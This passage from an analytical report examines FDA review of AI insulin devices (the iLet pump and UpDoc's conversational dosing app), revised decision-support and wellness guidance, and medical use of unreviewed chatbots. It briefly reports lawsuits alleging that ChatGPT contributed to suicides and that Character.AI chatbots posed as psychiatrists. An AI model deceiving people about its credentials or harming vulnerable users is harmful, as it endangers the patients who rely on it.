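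Severe episodes of low glucose, in which the person needed someone else's help, were too rare for a useful comparison, with ten in the iLet group and three in the smaller comparison group. The rate per person was about 1.6 times as high in the iLet group, but these counts are compatible with a ratio anywhere from 0.4 to 9. The iLet calculated a dose every five minutes, more than five million times during the trial, but for only 219 people, so the trial provides little evidence on rare harms.

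The iLet group also reported 214 episodes of high glucose, nearly all from failures of the tubing set that carries insulin under the skin, while the comparison group reported two. These counts are not comparable because the protocol required only iLet users to report tubing failures. Beta Bionics' summary of the trial for the FDA also lists two cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of having too little insulin, although Russell and colleagues found none. The difference is probably because the company's summary covers all 440 participants, including adults who used the iLet with a faster-acting insulin.

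The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from adaptation, because it did not test the same pump with its learning switched off. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review, describes a small trial in which an adaptive insulin calculator did no better than an ordinary one. Users accepted 79% of the adaptive calculator's meal doses and 94% of the ordinary one's, so distrust may have hidden a benefit.

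Evidence on long-term use is also limited. Beta Bionics' summary refers to "lifelong adaptive learning", but the trial lasted 13 weeks. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas* pools four 13-week studies, but they appear to be separate reports of this one trial.

### A talking insulin app

UpDoc is an app for adults with type 2 diabetes. The FDA (2025) cleared it on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the submission. Its predicate was d-Nav, an older program that calculates insulin doses. A clinician first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, doses and symptoms by typing or by talking to a conversational agent, and the app applies the clinician's rules.

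UpDoc (2026) announced in June that its app was the first FDA-cleared medical software to use large language models with patients. Neither of the FDA's public documents on the app mentions a language model. *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, says the app uses a language model for the conversation and a fixed algorithm to set the dose. The US health department's statement that no generative device has authorisation could still be right if it refers only to devices in which a generative model performs the medical function.

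The maker's summary describes several limits, including a default cap of 20% on each dose adjustment, which the clinician can change. If the plan allows an increase every three days, four increases of 20% would double the dose in about 12 days. The clinician's maximum dose is therefore a more important safeguard than the cap on each adjustment.

The app also reacts to symptoms without trying to diagnose them. A symptom listed in the plan can change the dose or lock the app. An unlisted symptom always locks it, and the app tells the patient to seek medical attention.

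### The changes UpDoc can make

The FDA authorised a change control plan along with the app. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* refers to six categories of change but lists only five, which is also the number in the maker's summary:

- default values and clinical definitions, including the highest dose a clinician can set and the symptoms the app recognises
- new insulin products and updated dose ranges
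- more dosing features, such as carbohydrate counting
- the app's layout, appearance and languages
- new ways of entering data, such as a connection to another glucose sensor

Every update must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose. All automated tests must pass. Imported data must match the values a patient would have entered by hand, with no unit-conversion errors. A maker can demand perfect scores from ordinary code, but hardly any learned model could meet that standard.

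Some permitted changes affect the safeguards. The maker could raise the maximum dose available to clinicians or redefine the symptoms that can trigger a lock. Carbohydrate counting would add a new way to calculate a dose, although the maker describes this category of change as an expansion within the cleared dosing logic.

None of the five categories covers replacing the language model. If UpDoc or its supplier changed the model, UpDoc would have to judge under the default rule whether the change could significantly affect safety.

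### What the public record leaves unknown

The FDA's decision summary has the entry "Not applicable" under both "Non-Clinical Performance" and "Clinical Studies". The maker did test the software, its security and its usability, and the FDA found this evidence adequate, but the public documents give no figures from these tests. A hospital cannot learn from them how often the agent mishears a number or overlooks a symptom, how many people took part in the usability studies, whether the app improves patients' glucose, or which language model the app uses.

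Deterministic dosing doesn't protect patients from wrong inputs. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the agent records 150, the app will apply the clinician's rule correctly to the wrong number. If the agent made such a mistake once in 1,000 readings, it would make ten a day among 10,000 patients who each report one reading a day. Repeating each number back to the patient would catch many of these mistakes. The lock on unlisted symptoms has a similar weakness, because it works only if the agent recognises that a patient who says "I feel funny" is reporting a symptom.

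The company's announcement mentions an earlier trial at Stanford, reported in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023). The trial compared 16 adults who used a voice program on a smart speaker with 16 under usual care. After eight weeks, 81% of the program's users had reached their glucose target, compared with 25% of the others. The program adjusted insulin doses an average of 7.3 times per person, compared with 1.6 under usual care, so the benefit probably came from more frequent adjustments.

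The trial supports this way of delivering care, but it did not test UpDoc's product. The program it tested followed fixed rules, and UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, acknowledges in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?* that it was a research system built before the product. None of the 16 users had severe low glucose, but in a group that small, this result is consistent with a risk of up to 17% over eight weeks.

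Both the iLet and UpDoc reached the market through 510(k) clearance, but only the iLet needed a randomised trial, probably mainly because the two are classified differently. The iLet controls a pump, and the special controls for such controllers require clinical data. UpDoc gives patients dosing instructions for their injections, and the FDA cleared it as a drug dose calculator, under a regulation named after lung-function calculators. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* notes that adding a conversational agent did not trigger a De Novo request. A company may therefore avoid years of work by designing a device that leaves the injection to the patient.

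### The design that passes

| | iLet | UpDoc |
|---|---|---|
| Intended patients | People aged 6 or over with type 1 diabetes | Adults with type 2 diabetes |
| What differs between patients | Learned estimates of insulin needs | The clinician's treatment plan |
| What stays fixed | The learning method and dose limits | The logic that turns inputs into a dose |
| Who sets the limits | Mostly the maker | The clinician, within the maker's maximum |
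| When a case falls outside them | Gives insulin based on past needs for a limited time if the sensor fails | Locks and sends the patient for medical help |

Other devices have similar designs. IDx-DR screens for one disease in adults not already diagnosed with it, and rejects photographs it cannot read. iSage Rx, another insulin program, uses rule-based protocols that a clinician orders (FDA, 2024).

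When a device has a narrow purpose, testers can recruit the right patients. A fixed core lets engineers test the most dangerous decisions with conventional methods, even if another part of the product is hard to predict. Clinicians can also see what they have authorised. Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that he had "neatly bounded" what the software may do for each of his patients, and that physicians at the first hospitals still double-check the software.

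A device can safely stop working only if the patient can manage without it. An eye-screening program can reject a photograph and refer the patient to a specialist. A pump that stopped all insulin whenever its sensor failed could put a person with type 1 diabetes in hospital, so the iLet needs a safe way to keep delivering insulin without sensor readings.

Fixed limits also serve some patients poorly. In the iLet trial, two children had such long periods of high glucose that they needed to be prescribed extra long-acting insulin, because the pump was already giving the most its algorithms allowed. UpDoc's lock could frustrate people with harmless complaints. A patient who mentions a symptom the plan doesn't cover, such as a sore throat, will lose access to dose advice until someone deals with the lock, and may decide not to mention the next symptom.

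A fixed core makes it possible to know in advance what the app will do, but it also limits what a better model can contribute. If UpDoc's agent learned in conversation that a patient had started skipping lunch, it could not lower the dose unless the clinician's plan had a rule for that. Steptoe expects later companies to give the language model a little more of the decision with each product. The 510(k) route could make this easier, because UpDoc can now serve as a predicate. Through a series of small steps, companies could then give the model decisions that the FDA would have examined much more closely in a single application.

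### One product that behaves as many

The philosophers Joshua Hatherley and Robert Sparrow argue that adapting a device to each patient or site makes one product behave like many different products. If they are right, a trial measures the average performance of these versions, and a doctor cannot assume that a device that did well at one hospital will do well at another.

The iLet trial suggests that this depends on what varies. The pumps tailored their doses to each user, but users' results became more alike. The standard deviation, which measures how widely results differ, fell from 1.2 to 0.7 percentage points for glycated haemoglobin in the iLet group and from 1.1 to 1.0 in the comparison group. For the share of time that glucose was in the target range, it fell from 19 to 9 points with the iLet and from 20 to 17 without it. Patients need different doses to reach the same glucose level,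 which is why doctors also tailor doses.

Hatherley and Sparrow's argument is stronger for devices whose success can't be measured quickly. The iLet's sensor shows within hours whether a dose was too large. If a cancer detector adapted itself to each hospital, two copies could diverge for years before anyone had enough confirmed cases to notice.

Even fixed software can perform differently from place to place. Vakili estimates that about 10% of the work of connecting UpDoc to patient records differs between health systems, and clinicians can write different treatment plans for similar patients. Good results at Stanford would therefore be only partial evidence of how the software would perform at the Cleveland Clinic. Makers could publish results for each site as well as the average, as Russell and colleagues did for the iLet.

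### Staying outside device review

A company avoids these demands if its software is not legally a device, or if the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules against it. In January 2026 the agency extended this non-enforcement to more products by revising its guidance on clinical decision support and on general wellness.

Decision-support software falls outside the legal definition of a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also work with medical information about a patient or medicine in general, support a health professional's decisions, and allow the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations.

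The FDA used to take the third condition to mean that software should offer a choice. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* quotes the 2022 guidance, which treated software as a device if it gave "a single, specific, selected output or solution" instead of a list. Under the new guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Akin's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* includes the example of software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a clinician to consider. The National Law Review reports that the FDA also dropped a passage that treated support for time-critical decisions as a reason to regulate software.

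Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) stresses that the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the law. Software that gives a single recommendation is still legally a device, but the agency is using its discretion not to enforce the rules. Covington also notes that the guidance does not explain how to decide whether only one option is clinically appropriate, so in practice developers will make that judgement about their own products.

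Single recommendations are quicker to use, but they make automation bias more of a concern. Doctors offered three antibiotics have to think about which one suits the patient, but they can accept a single suggestion without making that comparison. In the mammography experiment described earlier, even very experienced readers often went along with a wrong suggestion.

The new policy covers software for clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies apply to device software for patients and caregivers, so UpDoc would still need clearance. A program that suggested the same insulin dose to a doctor might not need it, provided the doctor could see how the program had reached the dose.

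Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA's policy of not enforcing device rules for consumer wellness products now expressly includes wearables that estimate blood pressure, oxygen or glucose without entering the body. The policy applies only if the readings are solely for wellness, pose no safety risk and do not replace an authorised medical device.

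The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* distinguishes two kinds of low-risk wellness software. The law excludes software from medical device regulation if it encourages a healthy lifestyle without referring to disease. Software that links healthy habits to a lower risk of a chronic disease is exempt only at the FDA's discretion, which can change quickly. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) reports that in mid-2025 the agency insisted that products for estimating blood pressure were medical devices. About six months later, it accepted that they could be wellness products.

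These exemptions depend on the maker's stated use, but customers may use the product differently. The special controls prevent an automated insulin controller from taking readings from an uncleared watch, but the watch's owner can still inject insulin based on those readings.

### Medical use of unreviewed tools

General chatbots are less likely to face device review because their makers can say they provide information on any subject. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said of tools such as ChatGPT that "we're not going to outrun that lion" (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). He added that the agency would guard against major safety concerns but would not shut down a tool over one inaccurate result.

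People already use these tools for serious problems. A *Harvard Business Review* ranking placed therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI in 2025, but Steptoe reported in mid-2026 that the FDA had authorised no AI device for mental health. OpenAI has disclosed that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. About a dozen lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides and other mental-health harms are before a court in San Francisco.

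This evidence shows that unreviewed tools are in wide use, but not whether they do more harm than good. Lawsuits cover people who were allegedly harmed, while people whom a chatbot persuaded to call a friend or a doctor have no reason to sue. These figures have no comparison group, so nobody can tell from them what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot.

Other authorities have started to act. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, Rhode Island followed in June 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission has demanded information from seven companies with companion chatbots. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI for practising medicine without a licence, alleging that its chatbots had posed as psychiatrists. Utah took the opposite approach and partnered with Doctronic on a pilot for AI prescription renewals, which the state's Department of Commerce announced in January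 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

### Whether strict testing moves risk elsewhere

If strict tests keep useful products off the market, patients may turn to untested ones. Suppose 1,000 people want advice about their medicines. A strictly tested app gives seriously wrong advice to 1% of its users but reaches only 100 people. The other 900 use a chatbot that gives seriously wrong advice to 5% of its users, so 46 people in total get seriously wrong advice. If a lighter test allowed apps with a 2% error rate, and these reached 500 people while the other 500 used the chatbot, the total would fall to 35.

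This argument is most convincing where people need help and no reviewed product offers it, as in mental health. It also applies when a reviewed product leaves a gap. For example, a patient whose insulin app has locked at 11 p.m. may well ask a chatbot what to do.

The benefit depends on what people would have used instead. Suppose 400 of the new app's 500 users would otherwise have asked a pharmacist, who is wrong 1% of the time. Before the change, the 1,000 people would have received 30 seriously wrong answers, and the lighter test would raise the total to 35. The benefit also nearly disappears if much worse apps pass the lighter test. If the new app's error rate were 4%, the total in the original example would be 45, almost the same as it was before the change.

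There are other reasons to doubt that strict testing is the main cause. Chatbots are cheap and will discuss anything, so many people would use them even if the FDA cleared more apps with narrow purposes. UpDoc's clearance took less than three months and required no clinical trial, so the requirements are not always prohibitive. Weak enforcement can also discourage testing, because a company that pays for a trial is at a disadvantage if a competitor can offer similar advice immediately by calling it information or wellness.

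Regulators can therefore speed up review for products that address an unmet need, and act against unreviewed products that give medical advice but are labelled as something else. The case for faster review is stronger if patients switch from unreviewed chatbots to cleared products. The health systems introducing UpDoc could find out by asking patients where else they go for insulin advice, both before and after they get the app, and what they do when the app locks.
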